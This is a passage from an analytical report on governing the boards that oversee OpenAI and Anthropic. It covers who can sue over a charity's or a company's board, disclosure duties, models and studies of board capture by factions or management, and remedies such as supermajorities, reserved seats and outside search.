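A nuisance claim would work equally well against a company that no foundation controls. So would claims under the consumer-protection and privacy laws that a coalition of 15 states, led by the Iowa Attorney General, has raised with OpenAI over the attack. Such cases can change what a company does, but they leave its directors in place. California may have chosen its approach because it is easier to prove that a company endangered the public than that its directors were disloyal to a mission.

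### Few staff and slow cases

Few charity boards receive as much attention as OpenAI's. Cindy Lott and colleagues counted about 355 full-time-equivalent staff overseeing charities across the states in *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (2016). The country had more than a million charities, or roughly 3,000 for each employee. Nearly a third of the offices doing this work had less than one full-time-equivalent employee for it.

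Cases against directors are correspondingly rare. Marion Fremont-Smith and Andras Kosaras searched press reports from 1995 to 2002 and found 152 cases of alleged wrongdoing by charities' directors and officers, about two thirds of them criminal. Their search would have missed the many cases that are settled quietly, but the results suggest that officials pay far more attention to theft than to boards that appoint their friends.

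Even a large office needs years to win a contested case. New York's attorney general sued the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights nonprofit, in August 2020. A jury found against the group and several of its leaders in February 2024, and that July the judge refused to appoint an outside monitor. The case took nearly four years, longer than OpenAI's board has existed in roughly its current form.

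OpenAI is a much bigger target than most charities, and the states negotiated with it effectively in 2025. They had leverage because the company needed them not to object to its restructuring. In an ordinary year, they have to start a case themselves. A second restructuring or a stock market listing would give them some of that leverage back, so they should save their largest demands about the board for those occasions.

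### Who can sue over a charity's board

A court can act only if someone with *standing*, the legal right to bring a case, asks it to. For a charity, that usually means the attorney general, the charity itself or someone with a formal role in it, such as a member. California's attorney general can also authorize a private person, called a *relator*, to sue on the state's behalf. Donors, customers and the people the charity was meant to help generally have no standing.

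The Foundation's directors were its only members under the 2016 bylaws. If that is still true, a lone dissenter such as Christiano could perhaps sue as a member on the Foundation's behalf. The other directors could then try to end the case by removing the dissenter, and Delaware has no clear equivalent of the California ruling that protects directors who lose their seats during a lawsuit.

Elon Musk sued as a donor, arguing that the roughly $38 million he gave OpenAI in its early years came with a binding promise to keep it a charity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, declined to join the case. A federal judge let it go to trial, but in May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. The case therefore did not settle whether OpenAI's directors had betrayed its mission, and it gives little help to donors who secured no such promise.

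The lawsuit did make OpenAI produce evidence. Kolter and Taylor testified about how the Foundation oversees the company. *OpenAI Report Card* cites other documents from the case on a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and director Adam D'Angelo all owned shares. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups, asked Bonta to investigate the contract.

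The coalition could only ask for enforcement, however strong its evidence, because campaigners are not parties to the 2025 agreement and cannot sue to enforce it. The states could have named an independent body as a third party with the right to go to court if they did not act within, say, 90 days. OpenAI would probably have resisted, since that body would be harder to satisfy with a meeting.

### Who can sue over a company's purpose or a trust's

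Shareholders may pool their stock to reach the legal threshold for enforcing a PBC's balancing duty. Anthropic's threshold is $2 million, about two millionths of the company at its May 2026 valuation. OpenAI Group's is 2 percent, which excludes nearly everyone except the Foundation, Microsoft and a few other very large investors.

The Foundation is the natural plaintiff at OpenAI, but nine of its eleven directors would be voting on whether to sue themselves. If they refused for selfish reasons, the attorney general of California or Delaware could object.

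Nobody has a similar route at Anthropic. Holding $2 million of stock entitles shareholders to sue the company's directors but not the trustees who chose them, and the trust probably isn't a charity that an attorney general could supervise.

If the trustees repeatedly appoint directors who never question management, they may have failed in their purpose. But the company, one of the few parties able to enforce the trust under its 2023 terms, is unlikely to complain about directors its managers like. OpenAI's structure is stronger on this point because the OpenAI Foundation's directors answer to at least one public official.

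### What Anthropic has to publish

As a listed company, Anthropic must disclose far more about its directors than OpenAI must. The four-day deadline for reporting resignations also applies when the board or the trust appoints a director between annual meetings, and the company must describe any arrangement under which someone selected the new director. Had this rule applied in February 2026, Anthropic's filing would have shown who chose Chris Liddell.

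Before each annual meeting, the company must describe its directors' backgrounds, committee seats and pay, and name any who missed more than a quarter of their meetings. It must also disclose deals worth over $120,000 in which a director has a material interest.

| Information | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival or departure of a director | Report within four business days | No public deadline; the Foundation's yearly tax return lists its directors |
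| Directors' dealings with the company | Yearly disclosure | Some dealings with the Foundation appear in its tax return; no general duty for OpenAI Group |
| Changes to the rules for choosing directors | Public filing of charter and bylaw changes | Company charter available from Delaware; tax return describes major changes to the Foundation's rules |
| Progress on the mission | Statement to shareholders at least every two years; the company plans a public report every year | Public report every year, under the 2025 agreements |

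The difference affects what researchers can find out. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) takes Anthropic's $1.26 billion operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 from the company's own filing, but has to rely on press reports and a private data service for OpenAI's finances. It concludes that leading AI companies ultimately resolve conflicts in favor of profit, whatever their legal structure. The two model delays that OpenAI's safety committee formally requested are slight evidence against such a broad conclusion, but the public learned of them only because Musk sued.

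Securities rules are designed to protect investors, so they are of limited use to everyone else. Anthropic must disclose a safety dispute if a director resigns over it, but not if the director loses the vote and stays. No rule specifically requires the company to announce a change of trustee, although the trustees choose most of its board. Investors can sue over false statements that cost them money, but they would have no claim over a true statement that the trust has left a seat empty for a year.

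OpenAI Group would have the same duties if it listed its shares. Ten state attorneys general have already asked the federal securities regulator to examine its listing plans, partly because state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of the stock, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering*. But a listing would not make the Foundation a public company, so the rule on directors' resignations would not apply if the Foundation removed Kolter or Christiano, who have no seats on OpenAI Group's board.

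On joining the Foundation's board, Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behavior and results that outsiders can verify. The Foundation could make that easier, without waiting for a listing, by publishing how many times its safety committee has asked for a delay and the dates of its meetings with the states. Neither disclosure would reveal how a model works, and the public could then check some of the commitments that campaigners now have to presume OpenAI has kept.

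## Preventing capture by a faction or by management

*Capture* means control of a board by a group whose interests or views differ from those the board should serve. The group may be a faction of directors with their own idea of the mission, the managers the board supervises, the organization's funders, or a government. Courts and attorneys general can do little about a board that slowly fills with like-minded people, because each appointment may be lawful.

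### Commitment, ideology and friendship

Directors of a mission body should agree about its purpose. Someone who doesn't care whether AI benefits humanity should not sit on the OpenAI Foundation's board. But people who fully accept that mission still disagree about questions it does not settle, such as whether to release a model now or after six more months of testing. A shared commitment has become a shared ideology when a board appoints only people who give the same answers to such questions.

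Members of a social circle may not share an ideology, but they have worked for the same employers or taken money from the same funders, and they may find it hard to embarrass one another. A board drawn from one circle could disagree strongly about AI and still overlook a colleague's conflict of interest.

The best evidence of capture would be a list of the candidates a board rejected. If the board repeatedly turned down qualified people who accepted the mission but wanted slower development, ideology would be the likely reason. Boards almost never publish such lists, so outsiders mostly depend on indirect signs. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when it has to disclose so little.

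| Who has captured the board | Signs in its appointments | Signs in its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A faction | New directors share an employer, funder or school of thought with whoever proposed them | Directors split along the same line on unrelated questions |
| Management | New directors are friends of the chief executive, or their companies do business with the developer | The board approves nearly everything, and critics leave early |
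| Funders | A seat follows a grant or an investment | The board reverses itself when a funder threatens to leave |
| A government | Recent officials, or people who hope for a government post, fill several seats | Decisions follow one agency's wishes, and contracts or licenses follow the decisions |

A single sign of capture is weak evidence. Two old colleagues may both be excellent directors, and a board may approve management's plans because they are good. A pattern over several appointments is stronger evidence.

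### A majority that picks its own kind

Suppose a seven-seat board fills its own vacancies and has split into factions of four and three. Directors leave one at a time, chosen at random, and each votes on their successor before leaving. The majority always chooses someone from its own faction.

When one of the four leaves, nothing changes. When one of the three leaves, the minority loses that seat for good. Each minority director has a 1 in 7 chance of being the next to go, so on average six sevenths of the minority survives each departure:

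Expected minority after n departures = 3 × (6/7)^n

| Departures | Expected minority | Chance that no minority director is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0% |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2% |
| 7 | 1.0 | 24% |
| 14 | 0.3 | 68% |

On a seven-member board with a six-year limit on service, all the original directors leave within six years, including the three in the minority. A 4–3 majority that chooses the replacements can therefore make the board unanimous in that time without removing anyone or breaking a rule.

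The result is less predictable if the departing director does not vote. The first departure has a 4 in 7 chance of coming from the majority, which would leave a 3 to 3 tie. If neither side gives way and nobody has a casting vote, the seat stays empty until someone else leaves. The side that still has three directors can then fill both seats and lead by 5 to 2. The original minority therefore has a 2 in 7 chance of gaining control solely through the order of departures.

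Real directors usually care about ability as well as loyalty. *Meritocracy and Homophily in Collegial Organizations* (Moisson and Tirole, 2026) models members who value both and would normally prefer a talented outsider to a mediocre ally. In the basic model, the majority may pick the mediocre ally when it leads by a single vote and could lose control, but it hires on merit when its lead is bigger. On a seven-member board, a 4 to 3 split is then the most dangerous. But if members value each additional ally more than the last, large majorities may discriminate more than small ones.

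Two other results from the model are relevant to AI developers. Members who expect to stay longer have more to gain from keeping control, which is an argument for term limits even if long-serving directors remain effective. And people who judge talent best in their own field tend to entrench themselves without meaning to, as when a board of bankers might fail to recognize a good safety researcher.

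### What a supermajority changes

Now suppose that filling a seat takes five of seven votes. The four can't appoint anyone alone, so the rule favors candidates whom at least one of the three will accept. If each side accepts only its own candidates, every vacancy stays open. After three departures, only four directors remain, too few to cast five votes even if they all agree.

Requiring two thirds of the directors in office avoids that problem but creates another. If a minority director leaves and the seat stays empty, the majority has four of the remaining six votes, which is exactly two thirds, and can fill the seat alone. A fixed requirement of five votes prevents this, but it protects a minority only while the minority has three directors. Protecting a minority of two would require a six-vote rule, and then any two directors could block everyone else.

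A rule meant to stop a faction can end up helping management if it causes deadlock. The chief executive keeps running the company while the directors disagree about who should fill a seat, as happened at OpenAI in 2023.

There is still a good theoretical case for requiring slightly more than a majority. *Dynamics of Evolving Social Groups* (Alon, Feldman and colleagues, 2016) places each member's opinion on a line and assumes that everyone votes for the candidate with the closer opinion. Members come up for re-election against a possible replacement. Under simple majority rule, a committee of fixed size can drift any distance from its starting point, because each replacement can shift the middle of the group a little, allowing a slightly more distant candidate to win the next vote. Requiring even one more vote limits the drift, and higher thresholds limit it further. These results assume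 the worst possible sequence of candidates, so they don't show how fast a real board would drift.

Requiring unanimity can backfire when a board is growing, as OpenAI's has been since 2023. In the same model, each new seat has two random candidates, and members all prefer the same one only when both are toward the same end of the line. As the group grows, it admits people closer and closer to the extremes. A founder's veto may not help. If the founder and more than half of the group must prefer the same candidate, new members end up at the opposite extreme from the founder, because enough members agree with the founder only when both candidates are far from the founder.

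By contrast, *A Theory of Organizational Dynamics* finds that unanimity serves an organization better in the long run than majority voting. In its model, three members replace one of their number in each period. Organizations with some internal disagreement also do better in the model than harmonious or bitterly divided ones. Three people can bargain more easily than eleven, so for a larger board it seems safer to require somewhat more than a majority, with a way to break deadlocks, than to require unanimity.

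### Evidence that boards choose people they know

Most of the evidence comes from large American companies, where shareholders formally elect directors but the sitting board nominates them. *Who Shall Govern?* (Westphal and Zajac, 1995) followed 413 such companies from 1986 to 1991. New directors tended to resemble the chief executive demographically when the chief executive was more powerful than the board, and to resemble the existing directors when the board was more powerful. Boards that were more similar to the chief executive also tended to award more generous chief executive pay. Weakening management may therefore only change whom the new directors resemble.

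Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, counted relationships through shared employers, schools, clubs and charities at 2,083 companies between 2000 and 2007. They measured a chief executive's power partly by rules that protect managers from shareholders, such as staggered boards. A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure was associated with 18 percent more ties between new directors and the chief executive. Controlling for industry and year reduced the estimate by about 30 percent, and power explained only a small part of who was appointed.

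Fracassi and Tate tested whether such ties do harm or simply reflect that chief executives know good people. They used directors' deaths and retirements, which are unlikely to result from a company's recent performance. Company value rose, relative to other departures, when a director with ties to the chief executive died or retired. Companies with more ties also made more acquisitions, and their bids cost shareholders $473 million on average, $354 million more than other companies' bids. About 69 percent of the directors with ties counted as independent under the formal rules, so formal independence is little evidence that a director lacks such ties.

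The harm was greatest where shareholders had weak rights. That is worrying for a mission body, which usually has no voters. However, the study measured shareholders' losses, not damage to a mission.

Ties to other directors look less harmful than ties to the chief executive. *Director Appointments*, by Cai, Nguyen and Walkling, examined 9,923 appointments from 2003 to 2014. Of the new directors, 69 percent had worked with a sitting director or with one of that director's colleagues, compared with 13 percent of all potential candidates. But a working relationship made an all-male board more likely to appoint a woman, and made boards more likely to appoint someone with a skill they lacked. Investors reacted well when complex companies appointed connected directors, perhaps because trust makes a board easier to run. They reacted badly when new directors had ties to the chief executive.

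### The charge against effective altruists

*Effective altruism* is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them regard AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, critics including the investor Vinod Khosla blamed the dismissal on the movement's influence over the directors.

Some OpenAI directors had ties to the effective altruism movement. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of a British charity that housed several of its organizations. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board, it disclosed that Karnofsky lived with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

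"Dominated" seems too strong a word for the effective altruism movement's position on OpenAI's board. Toner and McCauley held only two of the six seats in November 2023, and they could not have dismissed Altman without Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, neither of whom was known as an effective altruist. Stokel-Walker notes that a later review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal. The new board commissioned that review, so it is not conclusive.

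The charge fits Anthropic's first five trustees better. Zach Robinson ran an American charity at the center of the movement. Neil Buddy Shah had been a managing director of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded. Kanika Bahl's organization had received large grants on GiveWell's recommendation. Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy. Jason Matheny had founded, mostly with Open Philanthropy's money, the Georgetown research center where Toner worked.

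Even so, Shah, Bahl and Robinson did not behave like the majority in the seven-seat model. They chose as directors two technology executives from outside the movement, Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings. The trustees who have joined since 2025 also come from outside it.

The trustees' social ties may have mattered more than their ideology. Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei and has worked at Anthropic since 2025, so a trustee with ties to Karnofsky's organizations also had indirect ties to the founders. The trustees were at least as likely to trust the founders too readily as to impose an ideology on the company, as some critics feared they would.

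### The charge that business and government have replaced safety

By late 2026 many critics had the opposite complaint, that AI developers were filling these boards with executives and former officials. Only two of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors, Zico Kolter and Christiano, are known for work on AI safety. None of the current trustees of Anthropic's trust, or the directors it has chosen, is a safety researcher.

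Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic's listing documents play down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A trustee who had spent years on the subject would have been well placed to object, but the public cannot know whether any trustee did.

The companies can answer that a narrow specialist may be a poor overseer. Daniela Amodei told Kahn that the physicist Christopher Stubbs had followed the evidence even against his field's prevailing view, a useful habit for someone who has to question experts. Former officials may also know more about AI than people would guess from their titles. According to Anthropic, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had co-led California's working group on frontier AI. But he later took a job at Anthropic, which shows that expertise does not guarantee distance from management.

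Ties to management are a better sign of capture than a business background, which does not indicate capture by itself. OpenAI looks worse than Anthropic on such ties, because its two boards overlap heavily and two of its newest directors run companies that are its customers. There is less public evidence of such ties among the directors Anthropic's trust has chosen.

Christiano is relevant to both complaints. As one of Anthropic's first trustees, he belonged to the circle that critics of effective altruism wanted to break up. He is now one of the few safety experts at OpenAI, where other critics want more of them. He has said that his joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

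The two complaints are hard to satisfy together because the movement funded much of the early research on AI safety. A board that rejects everyone the movement has funded or employed would lose many of the best-qualified candidates. It would do better to recruit experts with different employers and funders, and to keep any one network below half of the seats.

### Elections and organized minorities

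When most members don't vote, a small faction can capture a board that the members elect. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, had about 750,000 members in 2004. They elected five of its 15 directors each year, and usually no more than about a tenth of members voted. At that turnout, a bloc of 38,000 people, or 5 percent of the membership, could win every open seat.

That year three candidates who wanted the club to support lower immigration got onto the ballot by petition. One was Richard Lamm, a former governor of Colorado. Paul Watson, a sitting director who supported them, had said his allies were three seats short of controlling the board. Some anti-immigration groups urged their supporters to join the club and vote.

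Former presidents of the club campaigned against the challengers, more than a fifth of the members voted, and all three challengers lost heavily. The unusual publicity probably saved the existing majority, since challengers running a quiet campaign in an ordinary year would have needed far fewer votes to win. The challengers complained that the club's leaders had used its resources against them. About 40 percent of voting members had backed a similar policy in a 1998 referendum, so some members could see the campaign as overdue reform while others saw a hostile takeover.

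At the National Rifle Association's 1977 annual meeting in Cincinnati, members who opposed gun control changed the bylaws and replaced leaders who had wanted to focus more on sport and conservation. Only a tiny fraction of the membership attended, but their decision set the organization's direction for decades.

Elections can also leave the incumbents in control. Cai and colleagues cite an earlier count in which only four of 13,384 elections of company directors were contested. A membership that wants real choice without sudden takeovers could require people to join a year before voting, elect a few directors at a time and let an outside body run the ballot. These rules wouldn't help if most members still didn't vote.

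### Remedies and their side effects

Dividing the seats among three bodies stops any one of them from choosing a majority, as long as the bodies are independent of each other. But a university center, a safety charity and a foundation might all depend on the same donor. Founders should therefore check who funds each body and who appoints its leaders, and check again every few years, since a donor could gain influence over all three later.

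**Reserved seats.** If an outside body fills two of the three minority seats in the seven-seat model, the expected minority after seven departures is 2.3 directors instead of 1. The outside body has to choose the directors itself, because a majority that fills a seat reserved for a safety expert can look for the most agreeable expert available.

Moisson and Tirole warn that quotas can lead to reverse discrimination, in which a weaker candidate gets a seat because of their group. That risk is smaller when the seat is reserved for a skill the board needs, though too narrow a definition of safety expertise could still exclude better candidates.

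**Outside search.** *Searching For Directors* (Ferri, Ou and Wang, 2023) compared new independent directors by who had recommended them. Of those proposed by search firms, 26 percent had worked directly with someone on the board, compared with 42 percent of those proposed by other independent directors. But when a search firm's candidate had such a tie, it was with the chief executive 70 percent of the time. Search firms also favored people with executive experience, so using a search firm could make a board of executives even more uniform.

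A committee with no managers on it should hire the search firm, write its instructions and ask it to disclose every candidate's ties to the chief executive. For a safety seat, the instructions should say that previous board experience is unnecessary.

Requiring a supermajority of five of seven votes to appoint a director is reasonable if an outside panel fills any seat that stays empty for six months. Moisson and Tirole find that when an outsider sometimes overrules a majority, the majority may hire more allies earlier as a buffer against losing control. The five-vote rule limits this tactic, because four directors can't add allies without a vote from the minority. The panel needs its own independent appointers, or a faction that controls it will have reason to prefer deadlock, which lets the panel fill the seat.

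If a board publishes its criteria before anyone suggests a name, outsiders can check its stated reasons for an appointment against them, but this constrains the board only if the criteria are specific. In Anthropic's announcement of Ben Bernanke's appointment, Shah said that the trustees look for expertise, independence and sound judgment, a description that would fit almost any eminent candidate. Far fewer would meet a requirement such as "able to question the results of a dangerous-capability test without help from company staff."

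Since 2003 a US rule has required listed companies to disclose what kind of person or firm recommended each new independent nominee. Ferri and colleagues could find this information for only 26 percent of the 20,746 directors they studied. A mission body that adopts a similar rule should make each appointment invalid until the body publishes the source of the recommendation, the criteria and any ties to management.
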